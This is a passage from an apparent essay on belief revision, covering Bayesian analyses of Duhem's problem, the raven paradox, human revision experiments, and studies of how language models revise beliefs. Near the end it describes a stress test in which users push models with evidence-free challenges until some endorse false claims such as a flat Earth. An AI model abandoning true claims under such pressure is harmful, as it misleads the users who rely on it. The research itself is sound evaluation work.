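Each entry in the last column is the product of the two entries before it, divided by the sum of those products, 0.174. Adding the first two rows of that column gives the new credence in N, 0.86, and adding the first and third gives the new credence in A, 0.14. After one surprising observation, the astronomer is a little less sure of Newton's law and fairly confident that there is an unseen planet.

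The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why the anomaly lowers the odds on A more than the odds on N. Newton's law does not predict an orbit by itself, so the probability of the anomaly given N is an average over what the astronomer thinks about planets: 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.157. If N is false, the probability is 0.5. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.314, which lowers the odds on N from 19 to about 6. For A, the same averaging gives 0.0345 against 0.5, a ratio of 0.069, which lowers the odds from 2.3 to 0.16. The ratio is lower for A because assuming A leaves only a 5% chance that the anomaly could be explained by Newton's law being wrong, whereas assuming N leaves a 30% chance that it could be explained by another planet.

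N and A are no longer independent after the anomaly, since the failure of either would explain it. If the planet is found, the probability of N returns to its original value of 0.95. (This calculation leaves out the further support Newton's law would gain if the planet were found close to its predicted position.) If the astronomer becomes certain that there is no further planet, the probability of N drops to 0.28.

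The second outcome occurred with Mercury, but astronomers kept Newton's law even after they failed to find Vulcan. The figure of 0.28 assumes that some alternative to Newton's law gives the anomaly a probability of 0.5. If the alternatives astronomers can think of give it a probability of only 0.02, the probability of N stays at 0.90 even without a further planet. This may partly explain why Newton's law survived until general relativity, a rival that predicted Mercury's motion.

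### The same credence with different neighbours

Changing one number at a time in the Uranus example, while N always starts at 0.95, gives very different results.

| Change to the example | N after the anomaly | A after the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| The astronomer starts with a credence of 0.99 in A | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| If Newton's law holds, a further planet would disturb Uranus with a probability of only 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
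| If there is no further planet, the rivals to Newton's law also give the anomaly a probability of 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The astronomer starts with the same confidence in Newton's law in the row where that confidence collapses as in the row where it does not move. So how strongly a belief resists revision depends on the beliefs connected to it as well as on its own credence.

The third row concerns how well the alternative to the auxiliary hypothesis would explain the anomaly. In *How to never be wrong*, Gershman (2018) argues that people's everyday theories tend to supply alternatives that explain anomalies well. People seem to expect few causes, each of which works almost without fail. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause produce its effect only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. A person with such expectations will nearly always have a good way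 to explain away evidence against a favoured theory. Gershman concludes that resistance to contrary evidence does not by itself show irrationality. He leaves open whether people are in fact rational when they resist it, and accepts that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings.

On this account, an ad hoc hypothesis is one that was improbable beforehand and makes the awkward evidence probable, so ad hoc excuses are not a special category. The hypotheses that Neptune and Vulcan existed both fit this definition.

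### The Moon and Newton's rivals

The fourth row matters most in the work of Jon Dorling, a philosopher of science who applied Bayes' rule to Duhem's problem in 1979. His example was the Moon, which appeared to be gradually speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace announced that Newtonian theory explained this, and astronomers considered it a triumph for the theory. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics. The same observations now counted against the theory, but astronomers treated them as a minor embarrassment.

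That looks like a double standard. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, shows that it need not be. Let T be Newtonian theory and H the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing, such as friction from the tides, was changing the Earth's rotation enough to make the Moon seem to speed up. Dorling estimates that a typical astronomer of the mid-nineteenth century had a credence of 0.9 in T and 0.6 in H. T and H together rule out the observed effect. If H is false, the effect is equally probable whether or not T is true. If T is false and H true, the effect depends on which rival theory is correct, and most of the serious rivals could not explain it either. Let r be the share of the credence in rival theories that belongs to those that could. Then

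new odds on T = old odds on T × 1 / (1 + r × old odds on H)

new odds on H = old odds on H × r × P(¬T)

Dorling sets r at 1/50, which he thinks is generous. The odds on T fall to 100/103 of their previous value, so the probability of T drops from 0.9 to 0.897. The odds on H fall to 1/500 of their previous value, so the probability of H drops from 0.6 to about 0.003.

The precision of the measurement does not appear in these formulas. Dorling first put the chance of getting the right sign and size by accident at 1/20, but that factor multiplies every term and cancels. When a prediction succeeds, the factor does not cancel, so if Laplace's calculation had been right, the precision would have favoured Newton by a factor of about 20. The same observations can therefore be strong evidence for a theory if it predicts them but only weak evidence against it if it doesn't.

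How well the alternatives to each belief explain the evidence matters more here than which belief starts with the higher credence. Dorling tests this by swapping the starting credences, so that T starts at 0.6 and H at 0.9. T still falls only to 0.56, while H drops to 0.067. He calls it "quite wrong" to suppose that the most probable belief in a refuted group generally loses the least credence. If we keep the swapped credences but raise r from 1/50 to 1/2, T falls to 0.21 and H only to 0.64.

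Dorling thinks this explains a difference between physics and much of social science. Marx predicted a long-run decline in workers' living standards under capitalism. Living standards rose instead, and rival theories could easily explain the rise, so r was close to 1 and the failed prediction seriously damaged his theory, whatever excuses were available.

These probabilities are reconstructions, because nineteenth-century astronomers didn't state their own. Dorling says that one can only guess at them from what scientists wrote, but he defends the guesses by arguing that the result survives large changes in them. Even with H starting at 0.99, T falls only from 0.9 to 0.75, and H falls to 0.165.

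### Learning only that two beliefs clash

Dorling's method requires an estimate of how well every rival theory, including those nobody has thought of, would explain the evidence. Michael Strevens proposed in 2001 to do without it. He supposed that the evidence affects the main hypothesis only by showing that it and the auxiliary are not both true. As Gershman sets out the result, with h for the main hypothesis, a for the auxiliary and d for the data,

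P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

For Uranus this gives 0.95 × 0.30 / 0.335, or 0.85, close to the 0.86 from the full calculation. The formula needs only two credences, and it implies that a main hypothesis is well protected when it is probable and its auxiliary is doubtful.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that the simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks. It requires the data to be exactly as probable if h is true and a is false as if h is false. That holds in the Uranus example, where both probabilities are 0.5, but not for the Moon, because most of Newton's rivals could not explain the Moon's motion without help. With Dorling's original credences, Strevens's formula lowers the probability of T to 0.78 instead of 0.897. With the swapped credences, it reverses the verdict, lowering T to 0.13 and H only to 0.78.

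Strevens replied that he had meant to isolate the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting the combination of h and a. He had already noted that the formula does not apply when the data bear on h in some other way. Gershman thinks such cases are probably rare, but the Moon example suggests they are not, since they arise whenever the rivals explain the data worse than a failure of the auxiliary would. The formula is exact, however, for someone who learns only that h and a are not both true.

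Rott's reversals in AGM theory have a parallel in Bayesian updating. If someone learns only that two beliefs are not both true, the one that was more probable always remains more probable, even if the two were not independent. Dorling's reversal requires evidence that also favors some of the remaining possibilities over others.

Some philosophers reject the Bayesian approach entirely. Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues that Bayesian reconstructions do not help solve the problem of which hypothesis to blame. She says scientists often solve such problems by using statistical methods to test the auxiliary hypotheses separately. Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesianism as a tool for analysing scientific method, recalls that she dismissively nicknamed the approach "Dorling's Homework Problem".

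She has a point about the word "ought". Two astronomers with different starting credences can both follow Bayes' rule and blame different hypotheses, and the rule does not determine whose starting credences were better. Airy attempted the kind of separate test she has in mind when he asked Adams about Uranus's distance from the Sun. But a Bayesian can treat the answer to such a question as further evidence. Her objection also matters less if the aim is to find out whether a reasoner's changes of mind fit its earlier beliefs.

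### Ravens and background beliefs

That aim runs into what Hase, Hofweber and colleagues call the problem of background beliefs (*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, 2024). They explain it through the raven paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945. A black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black. By the same principle, a green apple, which is neither black nor a raven, supports the claim that all non-black things are non-ravens. But the two claims are logically equivalent, so the green apple should support the claim about ravens too.

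Hase and colleagues imagine someone who has examined every object in the world except one and found that every raven so far is black. The last object could be a raven of another colour, but if it turns out to be a green apple, then all ravens are black. If a billion objects were left to examine, a green apple would be only very weak evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many unseen objects the observer believes there are.

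A background belief can even turn evidence for a hypothesis into evidence against it. Fitelson and Hawthorne's *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens* retells a 1967 example from the statistician I. J. Good. An observer knows that, alongside a million other birds, there are either 100 ravens, all black, or 1,000 black ravens and one white one. The observer picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as probable in the second case, so the observer should become less confident that all ravens are black, with a credence of 0.5 falling to 0.09.

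A second observer believes that there are 1,000 ravens either way, and that half are white if they are not all black. Observing the same black raven is twice as probable if all the ravens are black, so this observer's credence that they are all black rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Neither observer has made a mistake. Fitelson and Hawthorne describe confirmation as a relation between the evidence, the hypothesis and the background information.

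The usual Bayesian answer to Hempel's paradox is that a green apple does support the claim that all ravens are black, but so little that we mistake it for no support. Karmon (2026) objects that people see vastly more apples, shoes and tables than ravens, and that the tiny contributions add up. Suppose that either all ravens are black or half are. On the usual assumptions and a logarithmic measure of support, one black raven then contributes about 0.69, and all the non-black non-ravens that a person sees per black raven contribute about 0.5 in total. Someone who had never seen a raven could therefore learn their colour from indoor objects alone. If Karmon is right, the standard background assumptions need replacing. Good's example does not rely on them, so the lesson that Hase and colleagues draw from the ravens still holds.

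In a well-known 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both sides became more convinced of their original views. Many psychologists took this as proof of irrationality. Gershman describes a later analysis by Alan Jern and colleagues, in which a reader who suspects researchers of slanting their findings may treat an unwelcome study as evidence of that slant and can become more confident without violating Bayes' rule. The analysis doesn't show that the people in the experiment reasoned this way, because nobody had measured their suspicions beforehand.

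An experiment by Hayley Dorfman and colleagues, also reported by Gershman, used a better design because it controlled the background belief. Volunteers played prospectors choosing between two mines that yielded gold or rocks. In one condition, the experimenters told them that a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced a mine's contents with gold. In another, they were told that a bandit sometimes replaced the contents with rocks. Rocks are stronger evidence about the mine in the tycoon condition, because the tycoon never puts them there, whereas the bandit might have. The volunteers did learn more from bad outcomes in the tycoon condition than in the bandit condition, although they leaned towards optimism overall.

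Researchers testing a language model face the same choice. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in Newton's law, reads about the anomaly and moves to 0.94. Under the original Uranus figures, it should have moved to 0.86, so it moved too little. But if it also believes that the rivals to Newton's law would predict the same regular orbit, it should not have moved at all, and 0.94 is slightly too low. Hase and colleagues say they know of no earlier work on editing models' beliefs that took background beliefs into account when judging how the edited model behaved. They recommend identifying those beliefs by prompting the model or using probes.

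The tester should make that check before showing the model the evidence, by getting its credence in each auxiliary hypothesis and its estimate of how probable the evidence would be in each case. Almost any response is rational given some set of background beliefs, so a tester who looks for those beliefs only after a surprising answer can excuse almost any answer. Alternatively, the tester can state the background in the prompt, as Dorfman and colleagues did with the tycoon, but then has to check that the model accepts it.

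### Why credence is not an entrenchment ordering

Ranking a model's beliefs by credence, with the most probable the most entrenched, works as an entrenchment ordering when two beliefs clash. If the reasoner learns only that they are not both true, it ends up with less credence in the one that was less probable to begin with than in the other. This ranking also respects dominance, because a claim can never be more probable than something it implies.

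The trouble comes from conjunctiveness, the condition that "p and q" is as entrenched as the weaker of its two parts. If p and q are independent claims, each with a credence of 0.9, their conjunction has a credence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is lower than the credence of either claim.

This breaks the AGM rule for giving up a belief. Suppose the reasoner wants to stop believing "p and q". The rule keeps p if "(p and q) or p", which is equivalent to p, is more entrenched than "p and q". If credences set the ordering, p stays, because its credence is 0.9 and the credence of "p and q" is 0.81. The same reasoning keeps q. But p and q together imply "p and q", so the reasoner still believes "p and q".

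A Bayesian can be confident of each of several claims and still doubt their conjunction. Someone who makes fourteen independent statements, each with a credence of 0.95, should think it slightly more likely than not that at least one is false. AGM theory cannot represent this person, because it requires anyone who believes all fourteen statements to believe their conjunction too. Defining belief as credence above some threshold does not solve the problem. With a threshold of 0.85, a reasoner can believe p and believe q without believing "p and q", so the beliefs are not closed under logical consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, philosophers have proposed several elegant but mutually incompatible accounts of how all-or-nothing belief relates to degrees of belief.

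The mismatch is smaller when one belief is much less certain than the other. If p has a credence of 0.9 and q has 0.999, their conjunction has 0.899, almost the same as p alone. In Spohn's ranking theory, a conjunction is exactly as firm as its weakest part, even when its parts are almost equally firm, so doubts never accumulate, however many claims the reasoner joins.

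## Which beliefs people give up

Gärdenfors and Makinson expected a reasoner to give up a single fact before a law of nature, because the law explains more. Psychologists have tested whether people do this by giving them small problems. In each one, the experimenter states a general rule and a particular fact, draws the conclusion that follows, and then reports that the conclusion is false. Anyone who accepts the report has to give up the rule, the fact or both. In most of these experiments, people gave up the rule more often than the fact.

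### The general rule or the particular fact

In *Belief Change as Propositional Update*, Elio and Pelletier (1997) gave such problems to 120 students at the University of Alberta. Half saw the problems written with letters and nonsense syllables, and the other half saw them as a story about space exploration. In one story problem, the students know on Monday that aliens called Pylons live in any ancient ruin with a protective force field, and that no Pylons live in the tallest ruin. It follows that the tallest ruin has no force field, but on Tuesday they learn that it has one. The instructions said that the knowledge from both days was true and well established, and the students chose one of three "theories" to believe from then on.

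The force-field problem uses modus tollens, the inference from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p". Other problems use modus ponens, the inference from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", and then add "not q".

| Problem | Gave up only the rule | Gave up the rule and became unsure of the fact | Gave up only the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens, symbols | 37% | 38% | 25% |
| Modus ponens, story | 58% | 29% | 14% |
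| Modus tollens, symbols | 28% | 38% | 33% |
| Modus tollens, story | 29% | 54% | 17% |

The preference was weaker than these figures suggest. Two of the three options involved giving up the rule, so students choosing at random would have given it up 67% of the time, and these students did so 78% of the time. On the modus tollens problems with symbols, they gave it up no more often than chance. The preference is clearer in a later experiment with 35 students that used everyday topics. Some problems offered only two options, giving up the rule or giving up one or both of two facts. One concerned a photography club that did not admit outsiders, although a rule about its funding implied that it should have. On the two-option problems, students gave up the rule in 82% of their choices.

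Elio and Pelletier suggest that people treat the particular statements as observations and the rule as a summary of them. If a rule only summarises the data, it makes little sense to keep the rule and reject the data. This is reasonable for a rule about Pylons, but less so for Newton's law, which summarised a great many observations when a single one contradicted it. Elio and Pelletier accept that people do not always side with the data.

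Many people would rather doubt a claim than deny it. When Elio and Pelletier gave another 43 students the option of being unsure about both the rule and the fact, 44% chose it on the modus tollens problem. In *Belief revision and uncertain reasoning*, Politzer and Carles (2001) let 80 business students in Paris either doubt or deny each premise. Doubt made up 78% of the choices and denial 17%. Logically, anyone who accepts that the ruin has a force field and no Pylons should deny the rule, not just doubt it. But doubt makes sense if people take the rule to be only usually true.

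The same experiment showed that the preference does not depend on the word "if". Some problems used a statement of the form "p or q" or "not both p and q" instead of the rule. Across all the problems, students revised the compound statement 53% of the time, the simple fact 25% of the time, and both 17% of the time. Politzer and Carles think students may revise the compound statement more often for the fairly trivial reason that it contains more that could be wrong.

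Prior plausibility had a much larger effect. For their second experiment, Politzer and Carles wrote pairs of everyday rules that predicted the same outcome from different conditions. Nineteen judges rated one rule in each pair as far more plausible than the other. When new information contradicted what a rule implied, 36 psychology students revised the implausible rules 91% of the time and the plausible ones 44%. With plausible rules, they rejected the particular fact slightly more often than the rule. In 144 comparisons between paired rules, students revised only the implausible rule in 73 and only the plausible one in 4.

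This is roughly what we would expect from Bayes' theorem, since a clash between two beliefs makes the less probable one even less probable. If the rule and the fact are independent and both start at 0.95, both fall to 0.49, and there is no reason to give up one rather than the other. The comparison is only approximate, because Politzer and Carles did not vary how believable the facts were or ask the students for probabilities.

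A rule's plausibility seems to depend on how hard it is to think of exceptions, which psychologists call disabling conditions. For example, the rule that striking a match lights it fails if the match is wet. Politzer and Carles describe follow-up studies by Elio in which people tended to keep causal rules with few disabling conditions and drop those with many. The kind of rule may matter too. *On the epistemic entrenchment of different types of knowledge expressed as conditionals* compares promises, causal relationships and definitions, all written as "if p then q". Elio and Pelletier report that such types of knowledge appear to differ in entrenchment even when the wording is the same.

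In these experiments, as in Rott's reversals, people learn a further fact, not just that the rule and the original fact clash. Their choices therefore reflect how they think the further fact could have come about, so none of the experiments gives a direct ranking of the rule and the original fact.

### Explaining the conflict

*Reasoning from Inconsistency to Consistency* (Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi, 2004) presents a theory of how people resolve inconsistencies. In this theory, people reason with mental models, or representations of possible situations, and notice an inconsistency when they cannot build a single model in which every claim is true. They then drop any claim that looks especially dubious or that the new fact directly contradicts. If there is no such claim, they drop the one that fits the fact worst. They also use what they know about causes to explain how the conflict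 arose.

Elio and Pelletier had already sketched how mental models could account for the preference for dropping rules. On this account, people picture "if p then q" mainly as a situation in which p and q are both true. "Not q" conflicts with that picture but not with "p" on its own, so people drop the rule.

When people explain a contradiction, they can add details that were not in the claims they were given. *Domino effects in causal contradictions* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2015) describes an earlier study in which people read that anyone bitten by a viper dies, and that someone was bitten but did not die. People spontaneously concluded that the victim had received an antidote or had been wearing heavy clothing. They preferred these explanations even when they were also offered two simpler answers, that viper bites are not always deadly and that the viper had not bitten the person.

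People also give up claims that nothing has contradicted. In the first of three new experiments, 32 people read short stories. In one, David put a book on the shelf, the shelf collapsed, and the vase broke. After each story, they read that one of the events had not happened, then answered a question about one of the three. When they read that David had not put the book on the shelf, they accepted the other two events only 25% of the time. When they read that the shelf had not collapsed, most still believed that David had put the book there (84%), but few believed that the vase had broken (26%). In stories about unrelated events, such as a creak in a closet and a dripping tap, people still believed the uncontradicted events 79 to 89% of the time. This suggests that they weren't simply losing trust in the storyteller.

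In a second experiment, 20 people were asked only about uncontradicted events, and the pattern was the same. They accepted 49% of these events in the causal stories and 94% in the others. In a third experiment, 24 people rated likelihood on a scale from −3 to +3. Again, the earlier the contradiction came in the chain, the lower their average rating for later events.

Elio and Pelletier's students had done something similar. In one problem, a second rule led from the contradicted conclusion to a further conclusion. The students could logically have kept the further conclusion, but they became unsure of it in 81% of their choices.

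Khemlani and Johnson-Laird present their findings as evidence against minimal change. The findings do count against the idea that people keep as many of their old beliefs as consistency allows. They also count against a belief base that lists the three events as independent entries, since it would keep the belief that the shelf collapsed. But Rott criticized AGM theory because its postulates don't require the smallest change. In Grove's picture of possible situations, the nearest one in which David leaves the shelf alone is presumably one in which the shelf stays up. An AGM reasoner with that ordering would also stop believing that the shelf collapsed and the vase broke.

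*Cognitive changes from explanations* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2013) found in two experiments that people modified inconsistent claims faster when they already had an explanation in mind. However, *Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) found in five studies that people have more trouble detecting an inconsistency once they have explained it. A good explanation may therefore discourage people from checking their beliefs again.

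### Changing more than consistency requires

Computer scientists have begun to build this work into models of belief revision. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, give the example of Alice, who believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are both worried. Bob tells her that Charlie sleeps well because he has a coping strategy. In their model, Alice adds Bob's explanation to her beliefs, then removes other beliefs, not necessarily as few as possible, so that those left are consistent and still imply that Charlie sleeps well.

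Vasileiou and Yeoh list every simple fact that follows from Alice's beliefs before or after the revision, and measure the change as the proportion that follow only before or only after. If she drops the rule about insomnia only for Charlie, three of the six facts differ, so the change is 0.5. If she drops it for Diana as well, four differ, and the change is 0.67. The model allows both revisions and does not predict which one Alice will make. Vasileiou and Yeoh attribute that choice to her prior beliefs, scepticism and openness, which they do not model.

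In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with about 60 people each. In the first, people explained contradictions between a general rule and a fact, such as a worried person who can still concentrate. Of the classifiable explanations, 83% implied changing the rule and 17% the fact. In the second, people read explanations that others had written, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and 86% of the revisions were what the experimenters called non-minimal, which mostly meant changing a rule.

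That label is debatable. Vasileiou and colleagues count changing a rule as a larger change than changing a fact because a rule contains more information, but they acknowledge that the standard theory of belief bases treats dropping either one as equally valid. The second experiment also used only disabling conditions as explanations, which pointed people towards changing the rule.

The third experiment comes closer to measuring the size of the change. It replaced each general rule with four statements about specific cases, so that people could drop one and keep the rest. In 67% of the revisions, they changed more statements than consistency required. When one change would have been enough, they made an average of 2.14 changes in the simpler problems and 2.87 in those with a second rule. When the report contradicted both rules and at most two changes were needed, they made an average of 3.81.

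The extra changes need not be mistakes, though, because these people had also read an explanation, which is itself evidence. Someone who learns that a coping strategy lets one worried person concentrate has some reason to doubt that other worried people can't concentrate. A Bayesian might lower several credences in response, and a person asked to keep, alter or discard each statement might report this as several changes.

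### How people protect a theory

In all these problems, the experimenters intended people to accept the new fact. Elio and Pelletier say they assumed that any reluctance to change had been overcome, and they cite considerable evidence that people often reject, ignore or reinterpret unwelcome information. Researchers have to let people question the evidence to study that reluctance.

Clark Chinn and William Brewer set out the options in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993), which draws on the history of science and on research with students. Someone whose theory conflicts with new data can:

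- ignore the data
- reject them, for instance as a measurement error
- decide that the theory was never meant to cover them
- set them aside in the hope that the theory will explain them later
- reinterpret them so that they fit
- change something peripheral in the theory
- give up the theory for another one.

Bouvard, for example, considered rejecting the data on Uranus, while Le Verrier made a peripheral change by proposing another planet. Only the last response on the list abandons the core of the theory, so a researcher who records only whether people changed their minds will miss most of the ways they respond.

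Several of the other responses can be rational. Gershman's argument about auxiliary hypotheses applies to the viper example as well as to the planets. A Bayesian could well infer that the victim received an antidote, since antidotes exist and would make survival likely, and go on believing that viper bites are deadly. Reinterpreting data or suspecting an error can be justified in the same way if the reasoner already had grounds to think the new interpretation or the error likely. Ignoring data that one knows to be relevant is not rational, because Bayes' rule requires conditioning on everything learned.

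### Whether contrary evidence backfires

According to a stronger popular claim, contrary evidence makes people more convinced of what they already believe. *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, is the best-known source of this claim. They gave students a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some versions included a correction citing an official report that found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read the correction agreed more strongly with a statement that Iraq had the weapons than conservatives who did not read it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect.

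Stronger agreement with the survey statement isn't proof of a stronger conviction that Iraq had the weapons, because the statement included an auxiliary hypothesis, that Saddam Hussein had been able to hide or destroy them just before the troops arrived. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 0.6 that the weapons were there to be found, 0.2 that Iraq had hidden or destroyed them, and 0.2 that there were none. (These numbers are invented.) Learning that nobody found any rules out the first possibility and raises the other two to 0.5 each. The reader's credence that Iraq had the weapons drops from 0.8 to 0.5, while the credence in the survey statement rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The example doesn't show that the students reasoned this way.

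Nyhan and Reifler also found a backfire effect with a correction about tax cuts, but larger experiments have mostly found none. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people. None backfired, even though Wood and Porter chose politically divisive topics where the effect should have been most likely. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no backlash in three large survey experiments published in 2020, one of which was again about whether the death penalty deters crime. People often revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, and backfire may still occur in particular cases, but these experiments suggest that people usually move towards the evidence.

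*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, which Nyhan and Reifler later wrote with Porter and Wood, tested corrections of claims Donald Trump made about crime. The corrections gave people, including Trump's supporters, more accurate beliefs about crime but hardly changed what they thought of him. Political loyalties can therefore survive fact-checking without a backfire effect, because people can accept a correction and decide that little else depends on it.

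### Newly learned premises and old convictions

The premise experiments provide little evidence about how people treat such convictions. Elio and Pelletier acknowledge that being told to accept a sentence differs from believing it, and that real beliefs are hard to study in a laboratory. Their students had known the rule about Pylons for perhaps a minute. Nothing else they believed depended on it, and they had never used it to interpret anything. If they gave it up readily, that doesn't show they would give up a belief about gravity as easily.

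The plausible rules in Politzer and Carles's second experiment are closer to real background assumptions, because the students judged them by what they already knew. The students kept these rules more than half the time. But the experiment varied how plausible the rules were, not how central they were to the students' other beliefs. A person might find it very plausible that a particular shop is closed on Mondays and have no other belief that depends on it.

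*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) summarises a network model in which changing a central belief should shift many others, while changing an outlying one should shift few. A problem with two or three premises is too small to test this. In a better test, researchers would identify which other beliefs people derive from an assumption before contradicting it, and would compare that assumption with an equally probable belief on which little depends. They would also have to contradict the assumption more than once, since a single report can't show how much evidence it takes to change someone's mind.

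Where a belief came from may also matter. Elio and Pelletier speculate that people resist giving up beliefs they worked out for themselves, because the effort ties those beliefs to their other beliefs. They point to a 1977 study by Peter Wason in which people decided how to check whether a rule was true. Many were reluctant to change their answer even after seeing that the facts of the task contradicted it. In a different task, people trying to discover a rule from data did recognise and correct their mistakes.

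## Whether language models protect central beliefs more than peripheral ones

Three studies come close to testing whether a language model defends a central belief better than an equally probable one on which little depends, but each leaves out part of the comparison. *Epistemology of Language Models* (Kim and Thorne, 2024) set general scientific facts against side conditions. Sokol and colleagues challenged only claims they expected to be central. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared facts by how well the model knew related facts.

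### Explaining an observation or revising a fact

Kim and Thorne reasoned that if a model's knowledge is structured like Quine's web of belief, the model should keep general facts and explain conflicting observations some other way. They took 1,709 facts, such as "sharks live in oceans", from a collection of one-sentence school-level science statements. For each fact, GPT-3.5 wrote a conflicting observation, such as a report of a shark in a freshwater lake, and several possible explanations. The researchers then picked one explanation that preserved the general fact, by appealing either to an outside condition or to a mistake in the observation.

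Nine models did three tasks:

- Explanation: the model read the observation and chose the best explanation for it, either the plain negation of the fact ("sharks do not live in oceans") or the side condition. The prompt left out the fact itself, on the assumption that the model already knew it.
- Revision: the model read the observation and two statements, the general fact and a denial of the side condition, and chose the one "more likely to be revised".
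- Argument: the model read the fact, labelled as a hypothesis, and the observation, then wrote a conclusion.

The table gives the share of answers that spared the general fact, rounded to the nearest whole percentage.

| Model | Explanation | Revision | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Base | 61% | 81% | 6% |
| Flan-T5-Large | 66% | 49% | 13% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 81% | 34% | 11% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83% | 7% | 10% |
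| Llama2-7b-chat | 62% | 48% | 52% |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 64% | 43% | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 91% | 62% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 84% | 23% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 16% | 33% |

The explanation and revision tasks offer logically the same choice, because accepting a side condition means rejecting its denial. But GPT-4 kept the fact in 79.5% of its explanations and only 15.6% of its revisions, so it kept at least 64% of the facts in one task and gave them up in the other.

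Kim and Thorne suggest that models have seen many explanation tasks in training, and that such tasks lead them to add outside circumstances without revising existing knowledge. The revision task makes models compare the fact with the circumstance directly, and they do not favor the fact.

The wording could account for much of the difference. In the explanation task, the option that rejects the fact is "Sharks do not live in oceans", which doesn't explain why one shark is in a lake and claims far more than the observation supports. A model could avoid that option without having any tendency to protect the fact. "Some sharks do not live in oceans" would have been a fairer alternative.

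The revision question has the opposite problem, because "more likely to be revised" could mean either "more likely to be false" or "in need of editing, given this observation". On the second reading, the general fact is usually the right answer. A shark in a lake conflicts directly with "sharks live in oceans" and doesn't conflict with a statement that nothing unusual was going on. Revising the fact might also just mean adding "most", as in "most sharks live in oceans".

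The results for the four Flan-T5 models fit this suspicion. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of answers that preserved the general fact rose from 61% to 83% in the explanation task and fell from 81% to 7% in the revision task. The shares would move in opposite directions if larger models better understood what each task seems to require. If larger models were just less likely to preserve general facts, both shares should have fallen.

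Some of the answers are hard to defend if the question is read as asking which statement is false. Told "I observed that the kidney is not located in the abdomen", GPT-4 revised the kidney's location rather than the statement that the observation contained no mistake. On that reading, it should have doubted the observation. To see whether models generally avoid doubting observations, Kim and Thorne compared 125 cases in which the side explanation was an error in the observation with 125 in which it was an outside condition. Models kept the fact less often when keeping it meant denying the observation. They seem to treat what the prompt reports as something they must accept, much as the success postulate requires of an AGM reasoner.

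In the argument task, the GPT models tended to treat the question as a logic exercise. Given the hypothesis that cardboard is always nonmagnetic and an observation of magnetic cardboard, one model concluded that the hypothesis was incorrect and that not all cardboard is nonmagnetic. This conclusion is correct, but it counted as a failure to protect the fact. The scoring could also be lenient, counting "Monkeys can lay eggs" as protecting the fact that monkeys give birth to live young. The Flan-T5 models' low scores mean little, since roughly half of their answers were nonsensical or ambiguous.

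Ten people also took part, five in each of the first two tasks, with 100 questions each. All five in the explanation task kept the fact more than half the time, as did three of the five in the revision task. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 kept it far less often than the people in the revision task, so the wording doesn't lead everyone to give up the fact. But five people per task are too few to show what is typical. In Elio and Pelletier's larger experiments, most students gave up the general rule, so a model that does the same isn't obviously unlike a person.

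Kim and Thorne come closest to a like-for-like comparison, in a small training experiment with GPT-2, a much weaker model. They trained it on denials of ordinary encyclopaedic facts and, separately, on denials of general scientific facts. It ended up rejecting both kinds about equally often, though early in training it gave up the general facts sooner. When trained only on observations that conflicted with the general facts, it kept those facts. Kim and Thorne don't take this as evidence that the model protects general facts, because models often fail to infer the consequences of their training data.

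These results don't measure how central a belief is. Kim and Thorne call all general facts "core", including "black fur is a dominant trait in guinea pig", on which very little depends. GPT-3.5 made up the side conditions for the test, so they weren't beliefs that the models already held. The study does show that whether the same model appears to protect general facts can depend on how it is asked.

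### Pressure without evidence

Sokol and colleagues chose five claims for the role they seem to play in people's knowledge: the Earth is not flat, the Apollo landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4. A user began each conversation by stating the opposite of one claim, which the model rejected. The user then made up to twenty challenges, none of which offered evidence about the claim itself. Some appealed to friendship and trust, and some argued that a system that learned everything from data has no real knowledge. Others used the model's earlier admissions against it or criticised how it argued.

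They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly suspended judgement about the true one, but not if it only admitted that it wasn't certain. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They ran five fresh conversations for each model and claim.

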